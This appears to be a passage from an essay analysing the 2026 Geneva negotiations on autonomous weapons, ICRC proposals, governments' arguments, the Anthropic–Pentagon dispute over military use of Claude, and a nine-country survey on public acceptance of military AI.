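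The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent three years on a text. Its draft of December 2025, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group later changed this to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the older wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey put on record that it did not read the phrase as requiring constant direct control of a weapon.

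The group adopted the text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Earlier that day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had reported that diplomats feared the talks would fail. Consensus required changes to the draft. According to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian news report, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending it and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. That account is second-hand, but Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

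The International Committee of the Red Cross wants much firmer limits. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or that otherwise use descriptions of people to identify targets. It would allow other autonomous weapons to be used only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would rule out attacking a civilian bus carrying troops with such weapons, because the bus may be a lawful target while the army uses it but is not a military objective by nature.

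### Three standards on one road

Suppose an officer sends a weapon to circle over a road for two hours and attack whatever matches its target description.

| What the weapon looks for | US directive | Geneva text | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | Allowed after official review, if the attack is lawful | Allowed if the attack is lawful and people exercise control and judgment | Allowed within further limits |
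| A type of bus that the enemy uses to move troops | As for tanks | As for tanks | Forbidden |
| Men carrying rifles | As for tanks | As for tanks | Forbidden |

It would be hard to attack the buses or the riflemen lawfully, because the weapon would have to tell the buses from ordinary ones and the riflemen from shepherds. But under the American and Geneva standards, the officer and his lawyers would judge whether an attack was lawful, while the ICRC's rule would settle that question in advance.

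In another United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that a "specific group of targets" in the Geneva text means one that the people planning the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. So if the officer had picked out one column of tanks and the weapon only chose among them, the text apparently would not count the weapon as autonomous.

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, but not all those that target objects such as tanks. A tank's crew may die in an attack just as riflemen would, and nobody will have considered either group as individuals. Someone who believes that killing must remain a relation between persons therefore has as much reason to object to the attack on the tank. The ICRC defends its ban mainly by pointing to the weapons' likely effects. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons aimed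 at people would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire them. The danger to civilians and soldiers is partly a matter of accuracy, so a machine that reliably recognised surrender would weaken that objection. The fear of misuse would remain, as would the "fundamental ethical concerns for humanity" that the ICRC (2025) raised separately with the convention's members.

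None of this requires mercy. The Geneva group wanted human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and mercy goes beyond what the law requires. The ICRC's ban would still protect some opportunities for mercy, because a person would have to decide whether to attack someone on foot.

### Whether judgment before launch is enough

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* says that during the talks the chair asked whether people could exercise judgment indirectly, before a system selects and engages its target. The agreed text seems to permit this. Italy's delegate said it recognises judgment and control that people exercise "directly or indirectly".

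A decision before launch may well be enough to hold an officer accountable. On Himmelreich's account, the officer can answer for sending the weapon over the road even if he cannot explain why it hit a particular vehicle. Whether such a decision is also enough to prevent mistakes depends on how much can change before the weapon strikes. Suppose that each minute there is a 1 per cent chance of something that would make the officer call off the attack, such as a refugee convoy turning onto the road. If the weapon strikes after five minutes, the chance that his judgment is out of date is about 5 per cent. After two hours, it is about 70 per cent. Deciding in advance is therefore much better suited to a ship's defence against incoming missiles than to a weapon circling over a road.

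The ICRC makes the same point with its example of a bus, which may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes. Shorter missions over smaller areas would reduce the problem without requiring a person to approve each shot. They would not help someone like the soldier Orwell spared, because nobody could have known before launch that he would be holding up his trousers.

Davidovic's argument about AI agents applies even to a decision made minutes before launch, because the officer may be judging information that an agent has already selected and interpreted. She considered proposing a ban on using such agents to combine battlefield data and manage battles, but rejected it as unrealistic.

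### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The convention's 128 parties met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. Khaama Press, relaying a Reuters report, said about 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so one objection could have blocked the plan.

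The parties instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference settled on the word "elaborate" because some countries would not accept "negotiate", its Swiss president told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Diplomats accused Russia of deliberately dragging out the talks but said the Americans had looked for a compromise, the Guardian reported, according to РБК-Україна. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity, Anews reported.

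Three weeks earlier, on 29 October, 163 states had supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. The number was probably higher than about 100 for at least two reasons, that more states sit in the Assembly than belong to the convention and that a state can favour an instrument without wanting it to be binding. Campaigners see the Assembly as another place to negotiate, because a majority there can act without Russian or American consent. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and those most likely to stay out include some of the main developers of these weapons.

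### Why some governments think existing law is enough

Russia's delegate argued against new rules at a preparatory meeting in September, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that the laws of war already apply in full to weapons that use AI, that he saw no convincing argument for further bans, and that the weapons had "big advantages" which could reduce harm. He accepted that humans must control them but wanted each state to choose how. The United States had made a more detailed case for the weapons in a 2018 paper to the Geneva group, arguing that automated identification and guidance could help soldiers protect civilians.

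This is the official version of the accuracy view, and part of it is sound. The law already forbids an army to use a weapon that it cannot direct at a lawful target, and a total ban would also forbid any future weapon that made fewer mistakes. But the claim that these weapons will protect civilians needs evidence, and no government has published a test comparing people and machines on the same decisions. Also, if each state chooses its own form of control, the army whose judgment is in question decides whether that judgment was adequate.

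Better test results would not answer Pope Leo XIV's objection. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, he criticised political and military leaders who shirk responsibility by "delegating" decisions about life and death to machines. He called this a betrayal of the humanist principles that protect every civilisation. Sparrow fears that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what the machine does, whereas Leo thinks leaders are responsible and are trying to escape that responsibility. Leo's predecessor, Francis, went further in a speech to the G7 in June 2024, saying that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

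A defender of the weapons could reply to Leo that ministers are not shirking responsibility if they publish the test results, choose the safer weapon and answer in parliament for the deaths it causes. That seems right, but few governments meet these conditions, since they usually keep such results secret. The reply also does not answer Francis, who objects to letting the machine choose at all.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

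In the United States, Anthropic and the Defense Department fell out over who may limit the military's use of AI. Anthropic supplied the department with its AI model, Claude, but refused to let it use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them and proper oversight did not yet exist. The department demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Its spokesman said it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

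The two sides disagreed less about the weapons than about authority. Amodei objected to machines that make too many mistakes, an objection that enough progress could in principle remove. There is some democratic argument for the department's position, because voters can replace a government but not a company's managers. Yet a supplier who believes his product will kill the wrong people has a reason not to sell it for that use, even if the law permits it.

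The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts military contractors' use of its products, and the company sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measure. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it heard the case.

### What people in nine countries accept

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people about military AI, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online in January 2026. Participants rated how appropriate six uses were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three did not involve killing: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes and using drones to disrupt enemy communications. The other three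 were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

In every country people preferred the non-lethal uses on average, and they gave the fully autonomous lethal system the lowest rating. But Jungherr and colleagues report that its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (They give the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in overall support.

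The survey also asked whether people objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. This objection was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together. For the autonomous lethal system alone, people whose objection was one standard deviation stronger gave ratings 0.17 standard deviations lower, other answers being equal. Belief in AI's benefits for society mattered much more, raising the rating by 0.74. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that such people may regard AI as powerful and fear that their country will need it if its enemies have it.

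The six uses differ in more than lethality and autonomy, so the ratings cannot isolate the effect of removing the human. Participants received no information about error rates. In the American drone experiment, many people switched to the autonomous weapon when told it was slightly safer, so some of the unease in the nine countries may be about mistakes. The lethal system was also defensive, which people may find easier to accept than a weapon sent out to find and attack targets.

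### What public opinion can establish

A majority can be wrong about what is right, just as participants in the blame experiments could be wrong about who was responsible. But public opinion is direct evidence about Sparrow's claim that killing by robot expresses contempt, because that claim rests on convention, which depends partly on how people see the act. The survey did not ask about insult, but average ratings near or above the midpoint do not fit easily with the idea that most people see such weapons as an insult to the enemy.

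Public opinion may also have some legal weight. Under the First Additional Protocol, in cases that treaties do not cover, civilians and combatants remain protected by principles derived from humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch has used this passage, known as the Martens clause, to argue against autonomous weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can forbid anything by itself. Even if it can, this survey gives the argument only modest support, because respondents liked the autonomous lethal system least but mostly did not condemn it.

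Public opinion matters in another way when a government chooses how much danger to impose, and on whom. Citizens are entitled to a say in what their army does in their name, including whether to accept more danger to their own soldiers so that a person makes the decision. They have less right to accept that danger on behalf of foreign civilians. Jungherr and colleagues did not survey people in Ukraine or any other country with fighting on its territory, so their figures provide little evidence of what people living near a front line would choose.
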